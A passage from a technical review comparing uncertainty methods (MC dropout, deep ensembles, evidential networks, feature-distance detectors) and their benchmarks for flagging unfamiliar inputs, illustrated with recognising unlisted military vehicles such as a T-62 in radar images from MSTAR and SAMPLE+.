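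In the ten-weight problem, the KL divergence between the exact posterior and its approximation was infinite for dropout, 3.2 for a simple bell-curve approximation and 0.8 for the most flexible approximation tested. Dropout's value is infinite because dropout uses a finite set of weight settings, so this result does not show that its predictions were bad.

Some researchers still choose the dropout rate for accuracy, which is a poor guide to how well a model flags unfamiliar targets. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a search that led to a rate of 12.5 percent, chosen for accuracy.

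Defenders reply that dropout was never claimed to approximate every posterior. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) presents it as an approximation under a particular Bayesian setup, in which the user fixes the rate. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) describes a method called Concrete Dropout, which learns the rate from the data instead. Learning the rate answers the complaint that rates are arbitrary, but it gives the network no information about a T-62, because the rate still comes from images of listed vehicles.

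### When exact Bayesian inference is confident too

Even with an exact posterior, an uncertainty score may fail to flag an unfamiliar target. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) show this in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, using a model with only two hypotheses, whose predictions differ on every input. Once the data rule out one hypothesis, the other has all the probability, so epistemic uncertainty falls to zero everywhere, including far from the data.

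In the vehicle example, one hypothesis might be that every tracked vehicle is a T-72, and the other that every tracked vehicle is a ZIL-131. A few labelled T-72s would rule out the second. The model would then assign a 100% probability to a T-62 being a T-72, even though the Bayesian calculation was correct.

A single counterexample disproves the general claim that Bayesian uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs. Real networks can represent far more than two functions, and whether those that remain plausible after training disagree about a T-62 depends on the prior over functions. This prior is how plausible each possible input-output rule was before training, and it is determined by the network's architecture and the prior on its weights together.

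To study the effect without approximations, D'Angelo and Henning used Gaussian processes, which place a prior directly on functions. A kernel specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the relation fades with distance:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

The length l controls how quickly an observation's influence fades with distance. If the prior variance is 1 and the model has one exact observation, the variance at distance d from it is 1 − exp(−d²/l²). The standard deviation is 0.10 at d = 0.1l, 0.80 at d = l and 0.99 at d = 2l. Uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only near the data, as detecting unfamiliar targets requires.

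Infinitely wide ReLU networks also become Gaussian processes under a suitable prior on the weights, but their kernel lacks this simple dependence on distance. In experiments with two-dimensional data, their uncertainty was a poor guide to where the training points lay. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved similarly. The equivalence with Gaussian processes is proven, but the evidence that these networks detect unfamiliar inputs poorly comes from small problems.

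D'Angelo and Henning also tested exact inference on pairs of handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images per pair. They compared the least uncertain clothing image with the most uncertain test digit and found that the clothing image had lower uncertainty. The two groups' scores therefore overlapped, but this comparison does not show by how much.

There may also be a trade-off between recognising familiar things in new conditions and flagging unfamiliar ones. When the data followed a repeating pattern, a prior that encoded repetition had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF prior, but its predictions also stayed confident far beyond the data. Similarly, building in the assumption that snow doesn't change a tank's identity should help a recogniser name snow-covered T-72s, but it could also make the recogniser more confident about an unfamiliar tank, such as a T-62, when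 it is covered in snow.

### Larger networks may disagree less

Making the models bigger can also weaken the signal. Kirsch starts with an ensemble of ensembles. Suppose that, when shown a T-62, half of the individual networks give the T-72 a probability of 1 and the other half give the ZIL-131 a probability of 1. Their mutual information is 0.69. Now replace each network with the average of 100 such networks. The averages for the T-72 cluster around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the mutual information falls to about 0.005. Predictive entropy is still 0.69, so the T-62 now gets scores like those of an ambiguous view of a listed vehicle.

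Kirsch argues formally that disagreement between the groups vanishes as they grow. The networks within each group still disagree, but averaging hides this. Few developers would build an ensemble of ensembles, so the result matters in practice mainly if a single wide network already averages over many internal parts, as Kirsch suggests. This is a hypothesis, and Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations are possible.

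The experiments support it only partly. Kirsch sorted 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into progressively larger groups. As the groups grew, mutual information shrank and the AUROC for detecting house numbers slowly declined. The number of groups to compare also fell from 24 to 2, which could explain some of the decline. Less disagreement does not always make detection worse, though. In another test, wider networks trained on digits disagreed less, yet their AUROC for detecting clothing rose slightly. The average gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images also shrank, but AUROC depends on how the images rank, not on the size of that gap.

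An army that replaced its recogniser with a larger one would need to set the threshold again. If mutual information fell for every image, the old threshold could miss unfamiliar vehicles even though mutual information ranked the images as well as before.

### Conflict and ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to mutual information itself. They compare two learners judging an image with two possible labels, where the maximum score is 1. The first considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible for a given label and gets a mutual information of 0.28. The second is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1, considers both equally likely, and gets 1.00. The first learner seems to know less but has the lower score.

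They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. Its value also changes when the same spread of beliefs moves along the probability scale. It is 0.04 for beliefs spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.08 for those between 0.45 and 0.85. The calculations are correct, but whether they reveal a flaw depends on what one wants epistemic uncertainty to mean. Kirsch defends mutual information because it measures how much the model can be expected to learn from an image's label, and because it has performed well in practice.

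In an experiment more directly relevant to flagging, Wimmer and colleagues trained ten networks to separate tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons. The ensemble's uncertainty rose, as it should, but the increase was divided between the aleatoric and epistemic parts. An operator who looked only at mutual information, which measures the epistemic part, would have seen only some of the increase. Predictive entropy includes both parts, but it also flags ambiguous views of listed vehicles.

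### How much the objections rule out

The most important reply to the critics is that practical ensembles often do disagree about unfamiliar objects. The polygon test supports this, as does the original ensemble experiment, in which networks trained on digits disagreed about many letters. The proofs show that disagreement is not guaranteed, but none implies that an ensemble must agree about a T-62, so how often ensembles disagree has to be measured.

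The results about rays concern extreme inputs, which are less of a problem for cameras because a developer can reject images with impossible pixel values before they reach the network. Radar returns vary over a much wider range than camera pixels, so how well a similar check protects a radar system depends on how the developer rescales the returns.

A third reply is to change the network so that its confidence depends on distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that this works for RBF networks, which add up contributions that fade with distance from each training example. All K class probabilities are within ε of 1/K whenever the distance r to the nearest example satisfies

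r² ≥ (1/γ) ln( A / ln(1 + Kε) )

γ sets how quickly the contributions fade, and A is the largest total difference between the output weights of any two classes. With three classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, every probability is between 0.323 and 0.343 once r exceeds about 2.4. A ReLU network doesn't guarantee that its probabilities will become nearly equal as r grows.

Distance can be measured between raw pixels or between learned features, but both can fail. In raw pixels, a T-72 that has turned slightly may be farther from the T-72 training images than a T-62 in a familiar pose. Distances between learned features avoid that problem, but they fail if the features have collapsed, as they did for the dogs and cats. Ulmer and Cinà mention distance-aware networks as a possible remedy. To flag a T-62, such a network would have to preserve a detail like the fifth and sixth road wheels, even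 though the three-vehicle task does not require it.

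## Benchmarks of the three methods under distribution shift

Researchers measure how often dropout, ensembles and evidential networks stay confident on images they get wrong, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. They train a network on one collection of images, test it on another, and record how its accuracy and uncertainty score change. The results depend heavily on how the two collections differ and on how the tester defines success.

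### When a score rises too little

An uncertainty score can rise under distribution shift and still mislead. It rises too little if errors grow faster than the uncertainty that the model states. For a model that reports probabilities, the stated uncertainty is one minus the average confidence, and ideally it equals the error rate. The following figures are invented:

| | Summer images | Snow images |
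|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% |
| Average confidence | 96% | 75% |
| Error rate | 5% | 50% |
| Stated uncertainty | 4% | 25% |

From summer to snow, the recogniser's error rate rises by 45 percentage points but its stated uncertainty rises by only 21, so its overconfidence grows from 1 point to 25.

Suppose the operator accepts any name with a confidence of at least 80 percent and flags the rest. Of 1,000 snow images, 600 pass with an average confidence of 90 percent, but only 400 of those are named correctly. The remaining 400 images are flagged with an average confidence of 52.5 percent, and 100 of them are named correctly. The score still ranks the images usefully, since three quarters of the flagged names are wrong, compared with a third of the accepted ones. But an average confidence of 90 percent would lead the operator to expect only a tenth of the accepted names to be wrong.

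This definition must change for unfamiliar targets. If the T-62 isn't one of the recogniser's classes, every name it gives a T-62 is wrong and the error rate is 100 percent, yet a recogniser with three classes can't report a confidence below 33 percent. Vacuity and mutual information don't estimate an error rate. For new classes, a score therefore counts as rising too little if many unfamiliar targets stay below a threshold that the developer set on familiar images. Tests on altered images of familiar classes usually measure calibration, while tests on new classes usually measure AUROC.

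### The founding comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google and DeepMind set the pattern for later benchmarks with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had rigorously compared these methods at scale under distribution shift. Their comparison used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, text, and online advertising records.

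The benchmark included an ordinary softmax network, MC dropout and an ensemble of ten networks. It also included stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the weights, and temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out familiar images. Two other methods applied dropout or variational inference to the last layer alone. The benchmark didn't include evidential networks.

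Ovadia and colleagues first tested the methods on the digits, which they rotated or shifted sideways in growing steps. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for every method, so it hardly distinguished them, but the Brier score did. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, averaged here over the classes. For the three-vehicle recogniser's probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, it is 0.002 if the vehicle is a T-72 and 0.59 if it is a BTR-70. A method that makes the same mistakes with less confidence gets a lower (better) score.

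Variational inference had the worst accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score under heavy shift. Most methods made confident predictions with very low entropy on letters, which belong to none of the digit classes. Entropy therefore rose too little even on a simple problem where the unfamiliar inputs look easy to flag.

For the photographs, Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. All the pictures still showed listed classes. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy and calibration worsened as the corruption grew stronger. With mild corruption, the methods had similarly low calibration errors. With stronger corruption, ensembles had the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy. They were still less well calibrated than on clean images, so their lead over the other methods does not show that their uncertainty grew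 as fast as their errors.

An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many weights as one network, so its lead might come from size alone. The team checked this by doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks, and found no improvement under medium or heavy shift. This is reasonable evidence against the size explanation but not a full test, because doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights in most layers, still well short of a tenfold increase. The team also tried ensembles of up to 50 members on CIFAR-10, and most of the benefit came from the first five.

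Temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean images, but its calibration error grew considerably as the corruption got stronger. It uses a single number, which can correct only one degree of overconfidence. A developer who fits that number to the summer images in the invented example corrects a gap of 1 point, and the correction does not grow when it snows. On the digits, nearly every other method except the ordinary network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling under shift.

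Yet when the CIFAR-10 networks received photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of any method. Dividing the logits raises the entropy of familiar images too, so this result does not by itself show that temperature scaling is better at flagging unfamiliar ones. With a divisor of 2, the T-72 probability falls from 0.936 to 0.736, and the entropy rises from 0.27 to 0.75.

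Digitally corrupting images lets a tester increase the shift in steps while knowing the correct label for every image. Real changes of season, sensor or place are less orderly, so later researchers have also used images from different cameras and scanners. They have examined more closely how well a score ranks images, as opposed to how well it is calibrated, and how much the result depends on the formula that turns a network's outputs into a score.

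### New hospital scanners

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a naturally occurring shift in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They trained networks to recognise cancer in small tiles of lymph-node slides from three Dutch medical centres, which all used scanners from one manufacturer. The test images came either from the same centres or from two others with Philips and Hamamatsu scanners, which supplied a shifted set of about 256,000 tiles. A new scanner changes the colours and texture of an image but not the disease, much as a new infrared camera changes how a T-72 looks in an image.

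They measured the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. The tester removes the most uncertain images, a few more at each step, and plots the accuracy on those that remain. An area of 1 means perfect accuracy throughout. They trained every method ten times, using five networks per ensemble and ten passes for dropout. With mutual information as the score, the averages were:

| | Same scanners | New scanners |
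|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| MC dropout | 0.904 | 0.951 |

The ensemble did only slightly worse on the new scanners than on the familiar ones. Dropout seems to have done better on the new scanners, but its results on the familiar ones varied so much between runs (standard deviation 0.13) that one or two bad runs could explain the low average there. An army that trains its recogniser only once would have to test it to find out whether it had got a bad run.

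These areas are high partly because the networks were accurate before any images were removed. For a network that is right on 90 percent of the images, removing images at random gives an area of 0.90 and removing all the mistakes first gives 0.995, so the areas for a useless uncertainty score and a perfect one differ by less than 0.1.

The measure also can't show whether uncertainty rose on the new scanners. The tester removes the same shares of images from each set, whatever their scores, so scores that stayed as low on the new scanners as on the old ones could still produce a high area under the curve if they ranked the new images well. A deployed system has a fixed threshold, so if errors increase and the scores don't, more wrong labels will get through, and this curve won't show it.

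### Ships from other collections

The same comparison includes a task much closer to military work. Wang and colleagues trained networks on cropped photographs of six kinds of vessel, including container ships, fishing boats and ore carriers. They measured how well the uncertainty scores separated ordinary test pictures from pictures of ships in two other maritime collections, and from copies of the ordinary pictures with noise, frost, fog or raindrops added or the contrast altered. They ran similar tests with CIFAR-10 networks and pictures of house numbers and clothing.

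They also computed the uncertainty in several ways from the same outputs. Besides mutual information, they tried measures for credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. To build one, they took the lowest and highest probability that any member or pass gave each class. Suppose three members judge whether a vehicle is a tank or a truck, and give "tank" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The credal set contains every probability from 0.6 to 0.9. In Dempster–Shafer terms, this is a mass of 0.6 on the tank, 0.1 on the truck and 0.3 on the pair. The generalised Hartley measure multiplies the mass on each set by the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes in it and adds up the results:

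GH = Σ m(X) log₂ |X|

Here it equals 0.3. It brings back the sets of identities that an evidential network's opinion leaves out, but the calculation runs over every subset of the list. Twenty classes have more than a million subsets, so the calculation becomes impractical for a long list of targets.

The AUROC values were:

| Images compared with ordinary test images | Dropout, mutual information | Ensemble, mutual information | Dropout, Hartley | Ensemble, Hartley |
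|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships from other collections | 0.832 | 0.915 | 0.858 | 0.924 |
| Corrupted pictures of listed ships | 0.763 | 0.882 | 0.811 | 0.903 |
| House numbers (CIFAR-10 networks) | 0.729 | 0.782 | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| Clothing (CIFAR-10 networks) | 0.837 | 0.885 | 0.858 | 0.897 |

Ensembles beat dropout in every row of the table. The difference is large enough to matter to an operator for ships from other collections. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of familiar ships would catch about 12 of 20 ships from other collections with the ensemble and about 8 with dropout.

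The formula used to compute the uncertainty score also mattered. On house numbers, switching from mutual information to the Hartley measure improved the ensemble's result by 0.063, while switching from dropout to an ensemble improved the result for mutual information by 0.053. Dropout with the Hartley measure beat the ensemble with mutual information. Changing the formula requires no retraining. But like mutual information, the Hartley measure can't reveal a mistake that all the members share.

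This is one of the better results for ensembles, and ships are a more relevant subject than house numbers. However, the outside ships weren't necessarily unfamiliar targets. One of the two collections labels them only as "ship", so some may be container ships or fishing boats of the kinds in the training set. Other differences between the collections would still help a detector separate them. For example, Wang and colleagues discarded familiar crops below 256 by 256 pixels in area but kept outside crops down to 128 by 128. The networks took inputs of 224 by 224, so more of the outside pictures may have been enlarged and blurry. An uncertainty score that responds to blur would do well on this test but might fail to flag a sharp picture of a new frigate.

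The corrupted pictures contain only listed ships, but the ensemble's AUROC for them is nearly as high as for the outside ships. A threshold low enough to catch most of the outside ships would therefore also flag many listed ships in fog.

### Far and near unfamiliar images

House numbers are a standard "far" test for a network trained on animals and vehicles because they share no classes with the training set and look little like it. The ensemble did worse on them than on the ships, even though images so unlike the training set should be easy to flag.

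Tests on very different images can also give different results when the two datasets are swapped. Wang and colleagues trained networks on house numbers and tested whether they flagged CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar. Mutual information had an average AUROC of 0.977 across six methods, including dropout and ensembles. The average was only 0.766 when they trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers. The difference between two kinds of image is therefore a poor guide to whether the uncertainty score will rise, because the score also depends on what the network had to learn. An army can't assume that its tank recogniser will flag ships because a ship recogniser flagged tanks.

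Near tests use new classes that resemble the ones the model was trained on. They are usually harder than far tests, as the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark showed for the top-probability baseline. Evidential networks have the same difficulty. In Shen and colleagues' tests, EDL was worse at flagging images from Tiny ImageNet than images of house numbers.

The methods' ranking may change less than their scores. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods, including evidential networks, separately on near and far images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the near set and the far sets from OpenOOD, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph, the correlation was 0.74. The near set for these networks was unusually apt because it consisted of drawings, dolls and animals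 whose faces a face detector had accepted. The far sets were general photographs of objects and places.

This may help a buyer, because a far test is much easier to set up than a near one. But a method can rank first of fourteen on near images and still miss most of them. CIFAR-100 also isn't especially near by military standards, since its bicycles and wolves differ from CIFAR-10's trucks and dogs far more than a T-62 differs from a T-72.

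### Detectors that measure distance between features

Some detectors measure how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal features, instead of using the predicted probabilities. They are natural alternatives to the three methods because they need only one ordinary network and a record of its features for the training images.

The simplest version finds the training images whose features are most similar and uses the distance to, say, the fiftieth nearest. Another summarises each class by its average features μ and measures the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies:

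d(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the image's list of features and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary, separately and together. Suppose one feature of T-72 images has a standard deviation of 2, another has 0.5, and the two are unrelated. An image 2 units from the average on the first feature has a distance of 1, while an image 2 units away on the second has a distance of 16, because the second feature rarely varies that much. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class.

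Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared such detectors with the three methods on CIFAR-10. The test images were random noise, house numbers and 50 CIFAR-100 classes. The AUROC values include Ray's own detector, a modified Mahalanobis method:

| Detector | Noise | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.914 | 0.859 | 0.827 |
| MC dropout | 0.905 | 0.875 | 0.839 |
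| Deep ensemble | 0.893 | 0.877 | 0.878 |
| EDL, vacuity | 0.937 | 0.843 | 0.795 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.991 | 0.850 | 0.849 |
| Standard Mahalanobis | 0.856 | 0.607 | 0.575 |
| Ray's detector | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.908 |

A buyer who tested with noise would prefer EDL to an ensemble, although the ensemble is clearly better on real objects. The ensemble's score hardly changes across the columns, while EDL's falls by 0.14. The methods rank in nearly the same order on house numbers and on the CIFAR-100 classes, as Paplhám and colleagues' results would suggest, but the order on noise is different, so noise is a poor substitute for unfamiliar objects.

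The CIFAR-100 column isn't a near test, although other researchers treat CIFAR-100 as near. Ray removed the classes that resembled one in CIFAR-10 and kept only those with no direct counterpart there, such as flowers and household items. A comparable military test would include shipping containers but leave out the T-62, which resembles tanks the classifier already knows.

The results also don't show that feature distances generally beat uncertainty scores. Nearest neighbours beat the ensemble only on noise, and the standard Mahalanobis detector was barely better than chance on the objects. Ray's version did much better by rescaling the features to a common length and adding some from the middle of the network. Middle layers may retain details, such as texture, that later layers discard. The average AUROC was 0.927 with last-stage features alone and 0.937 or 0.948 with both sets, depending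 on the training loss. This improvement is consistent with feature collapse losing useful detail, but it is small.

The networks in Ray's comparison also differed in accuracy, so some of the gaps in the table may come from the networks rather than the detection methods. The ensemble classified 95.3 percent of the familiar images correctly, the dropout network 93.0 percent and the evidential network 82.0 percent. The nearest-neighbour and standard Mahalanobis detectors ran on an ordinary network with 87.1 percent accuracy, and Ray's own detector ran on one with 93.1 percent. The increase from 87.1 to 95.3 percent is a lot to gain from averaging five networks, so the ensemble's members were probably better trained than the ordinary network.

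Other laboratories' results on the same test confirm how much the training matters. For EDL on house numbers, Ray measured 0.843 and Shen and colleagues measured 0.962. For ensembles, Ray measured 0.877 using the variance of the members' probabilities, and Wang and colleagues measured 0.782 using mutual information. These differences are larger than those Ray found between dropout, the ensemble and EDL, so a ranking from one laboratory is weak grounds for choosing a method for another network.

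### Finding mistakes on familiar images

An uncertainty score that fails to flag new classes may still flag misclassified examples of known ones. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on their repeatedly labelled images by comparing a network's probabilities with the distribution of human labels. They called the avoidable part of the network's error its regret.

The size of the regret depends on how one measures error. Suppose 90 percent of analysts call a vehicle a T-72 and the rest call it a BTR-70, while the network gives the T-72 a probability of 0.55. Under the logarithmic loss, the regret is 0.29 because the network should have been more confident. If only the reported name counts, the regret is zero because T-72 is the best available answer.

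With the logarithmic loss, evidential networks were far ahead on CIFAR-10. The figures below show how well each method's epistemic score ranked the images, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one:

| Method | Ranking by total error | Ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|
| EDL | 0.058 | 0.153 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.495 | 0.478 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.573 | 0.540 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.591 | 0.557 |

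This is the strongest result for evidential networks in these benchmarks, but part of it may come from the loss. An ordinary network can give a class a probability of one in a hundred million. If one annotator in 50 chose that class, that adds 0.37 to the average loss, and the network's score does little to predict it. An evidential network adds one to the evidence for every class, so its probabilities rarely get so small. Its loss therefore depends more on how evenly it spreads probability across the classes, which vacuity tracks closely. Paplhám and colleagues found that rankings of the methods on CIFAR-10 under different losses agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.44.

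EDL's lead also disappeared on other images. A combined measure shows how far each method's scores fall from the best possible trade-off between accepting many images and avoiding errors, with 0 again the best. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.06 for EDL, 0.26 for the ensemble and 0.29 for dropout at the lower rate. On eight other collections, with subjects such as plankton, trees and turkeys, EDL beat the ensemble on two, tied on one and lost on five. For the age estimator, the three methods were practically equal. EDL ran without its penalty on misleading evidence in these later tests, because any penalty made the age predictions collapse into a uniform distribution.

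On CIFAR-10, a method's success at this task barely predicted its success at flagging unfamiliar images. The ranking of the fourteen methods by regret correlated at 0.18 with their ranking on near unfamiliar images and at 0.04 with their ranking on far ones. The correlations were higher for the age estimator, at 0.64 and 0.47. A recogniser whose score reliably catches misidentified snow-covered T-72s may therefore be no better than average at flagging T-62s, so a buyer who needs both abilities has to test them separately.

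### Tuning a detector on the test

Many detectors have settings that a developer must choose, such as the number of neighbours or the dropout rate. If the developer chooses them by testing the detector on the benchmark's unfamiliar images, the result overstates how well the detector will perform on other unfamiliar images. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* showed that this effect can be large, reporting a sevenfold rise in one detector's miss rate.

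Ray's detector is a partial case. Its last component is a small network that combines the Mahalanobis distance with two other scores, and it was trained on familiar and unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images were 5,000 house numbers and some random noise. Ray then tested the detector on different pictures of house numbers and more random noise. The detector could not have memorised the test pictures, but it had already learned what house numbers look like.

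Training on house numbers made little difference here. A version trained on noise alone had an AUROC of 0.922 on house numbers, slightly above the 0.916 of the corresponding version trained on both. The perfect score on noise is less impressive because every version had been trained on noise.

Ray's results still reflect a subtler kind of tuning, because Ray tried four versions and presented the one with the best average on the test images, 0.948, as the final detector. The default version, which adds a loss that pulls images of the same class closer together, averaged 0.937, and Ray concludes that such tight clusters harm detection. But across five random starts, the default version's average had a standard deviation of 0.0085. If all four versions were equally good and varied that much, the best of them would beat their true level by about 0.009 on average by luck, which is most of the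 reported gain.

A military developer faces the same temptation with fewer images. If the developer has pictures of only three unlisted vehicles and uses them all to choose the method, the formula and the threshold, none are left for measuring the miss rate. At least one vehicle type would have to be set aside until every choice was final. Results on photographs and tissue slides can't replace that test, because they don't show how easily a network trained on only one of the two tanks would confuse a T-62 with a T-72.

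## Experiments on rejecting confuser vehicles in radar images

The standard data set for radar research contains both the T-72 and the T-62, so researchers can train a network on the first tank and test whether its uncertainty score rises for the second. Published experiments have tested ensembles more directly than dropout or evidential networks. The results depend heavily on which vehicles the network was trained on and whether the training images came from a real radar.

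### Why radar is a hard case

A tank appears in a radar image mostly as a cluster of bright points where its corners, plates and edges reflect the pulse back to the sensor. If the tank turns slightly, some of those points vanish and others appear. According to *Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2023), targets vary "violently" with orientation, and a network's accuracy drops sharply at angles far from those in its training set. A T-72 at a new angle may therefore look less familiar to the network than a T-62 at a familiar angle.

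Radar images also have a grainy pattern called speckle, because each pixel combines echoes from many small surfaces, and these echoes strengthen or cancel one another. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, add that thermal noise and surrounding clutter make different vehicles look more alike. Zhou and colleagues warn that methods developed for photographs do not always work on radar images without adaptation.

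A developer therefore needs images of each vehicle from many directions, and real ones are expensive. Ten vehicles at 72 headings, three elevations and four configurations would require 8,640 images. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) describe the usual substitute, a simulator that bounces rays off a three-dimensional model of the vehicle and calculates the returning echoes. This is much cheaper, but the simulated images do not match measured ones exactly. A network trained on simulations may flag a real T-72 as unfamiliar because of these differences rather than because of its type.

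### MSTAR, SAMPLE and SAMPLE+

The standard data set is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which came out of a DARPA programme in the 1990s. The version that most researchers use has ten types of vehicle, including the T-62, T-72, BTR-70, ZIL-131, a bulldozer and a self-propelled howitzer. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) reports that this version has 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images.

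In the standard test, the network is trained on images taken at a downward radar angle of 17 degrees and tested on images taken at 15 degrees. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) uses this arrangement for its main test of rejecting unknown vehicles. The two-degree difference barely changes the view, so test images of known vehicles closely resemble the training images. A detector can therefore wrongly flag few known vehicles in the test but many more in the field, where a tank of a known type may appear at a different elevation or with different equipment.

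SAMPLE, the Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment, pairs measured radar images with simulated ones of the same vehicles. A developer can train on the simulated images and test on the measured ones, as an army would have to for an enemy vehicle it knew only from photographs and drawings. SAMPLE+ adds more MSTAR vehicles to SAMPLE, so some can serve as targets and others as confusers.

### Swapping the known and unknown vehicles

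Lee and Kim showed how much a result can depend on the choice of known vehicles. They trained a radar network on five MSTAR vehicles and treated the other five as unknown. The top softmax probability separated known from unknown vehicles relatively well over 3,502 test images. When they swapped the two sets and retrained the network, the separation was much worse.

The best threshold was nearly the same in both tests, but it worked far less well in the second. Lee and Kim chose it using all the test images, including those of unknown vehicles, so a threshold fixed in advance could have done worse in both tests.

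The T-62 and the T-72 were in the same group of five, so the network was trained on both tanks or neither. The experiment therefore did not show whether a network trained on the T-72 but not the T-62 would flag a T-62 as unfamiliar. An average over many unknown vehicles can also leave this unclear, so a buyer should ask for a separate result for each pair of similar vehicles.

### Twenty-five networks and the held-out confusers

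Flynn and colleagues carried out the most direct test of an ensemble on confusers. Ebersole and Zelnio work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The team divided the SAMPLE+ vehicles into three groups:

1. The networks learned to name ten target vehicles.
2. They also trained on three confuser classes, without names, and learned to reject them.
3. The remaining classes were held out of training and appeared only in the test.

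Every network was a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers. The team trained 25 at a time on the same images, starting each from different random weights. The training set contained simulated images of the first two groups and between 0 and 250 measured ones. If spread evenly over 13 classes, 250 images would be about 19 per class. The test used only measured images.

The score was not predictive entropy or mutual information. It was the feature magnitude, which is the length of the list of 128 numbers that enters a network's last layer:

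Fₘ = √( Σⱼ Pₘⱼ² )

Here Pₘⱼ is feature j in network m. The ensemble's score is the average of Fₘ over its networks, and a low score marks the vehicle as a confuser.

Magnitude can work as a score because the training loss pushes it up for targets and down for confusers. The loss has two parts. The first rewards a correct name for a target and equal probabilities for a training confuser. The second, multiplied by a weight λ, is

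for a target: max(50 − F, 0)²

for a training confuser: F²

A target with a magnitude of 30 adds 400λ to the loss, while one with a magnitude of 50 or more adds nothing. A training confuser adds 900λ at a magnitude of 30 and 25λ at 5. The loss is meant to lead to low magnitudes for held-out confusers too, although none of its terms involves them.

The main results were:

| | One network, no measured images | 25 averaged, no measured images | One network, 250 measured images | 25 averaged, 250 measured images |
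|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, targets against confusers | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.912 | 0.952 |
| Accuracy on targets alone | 43.2% | 35.2% | 86.2% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy with confusers included | 41.2% | 31.6% | 71.0% | 74.0% |

With 250 measured images, averaging 25 networks improved every measure. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the targets would catch about 12 of 20 confusers with one network and about 15 with the ensemble. Adding the 250 measured images to a single network's training data raised the AUROC by 0.089, more than the 0.040 gained by going from one network to 25.

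When trained without measured images, the ensemble did worse than a single network. Under the same assumption about the curves, it would catch about 6 of 20 confusers instead of 7, and it named barely a third of the targets correctly. Flynn and colleagues suggest that averaging reinforced the poor performance of the individual networks, and their single simulation-trained network was indeed strongly biased towards several classes. If most members mistake one vehicle for another because the simulator got the same detail wrong, their shared error outweighs the few correct members in the average.

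Flynn and colleagues write that ensembling improved the AUROC regardless of the number of measured images, but their table shows the fall from 0.823 to 0.797. Both could be true if the single network in the table was better than most of the 25, though they do not say so.

The fall may also be partly chance. The team also tried combining the networks with a small additional network that learns how much to rely on each member's outputs. With no measured images, this method's AUROC was 0.813. As the paper describes them, both methods reject confusers using the same average magnitude, so their AUROCs should have been identical. The unexplained difference of 0.016 is more than half the size of the fall. With 250 measured images, the two AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.951 and 0.952, so the benefit of ensembling there looks more secure.

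### Magnitude instead of disagreement

The score behind the 0.952 result is the average feature magnitude across the networks, so the result doesn't measure how well their disagreement, the uncertainty that deep ensembles are supposed to capture, identifies confusers. Suppose one network classifies a T-62 as a T-72 with full confidence, another classifies it as a truck with full confidence, and both have a feature magnitude of 50, which is typical of a target. Mutual information would be at its maximum for two networks, but the score would not flag the T-62. If both networks instead classified it as a T-72 with a magnitude of 10, the score would flag it despite their agreement.

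Averaging magnitudes probably helps because it reduces the error that comes from each network's random starting weights. Averaging 25 independent errors cuts their typical size to a fifth, which makes a weak difference between targets and confusers easier to detect, but it can't create a difference that is absent from the individual networks.

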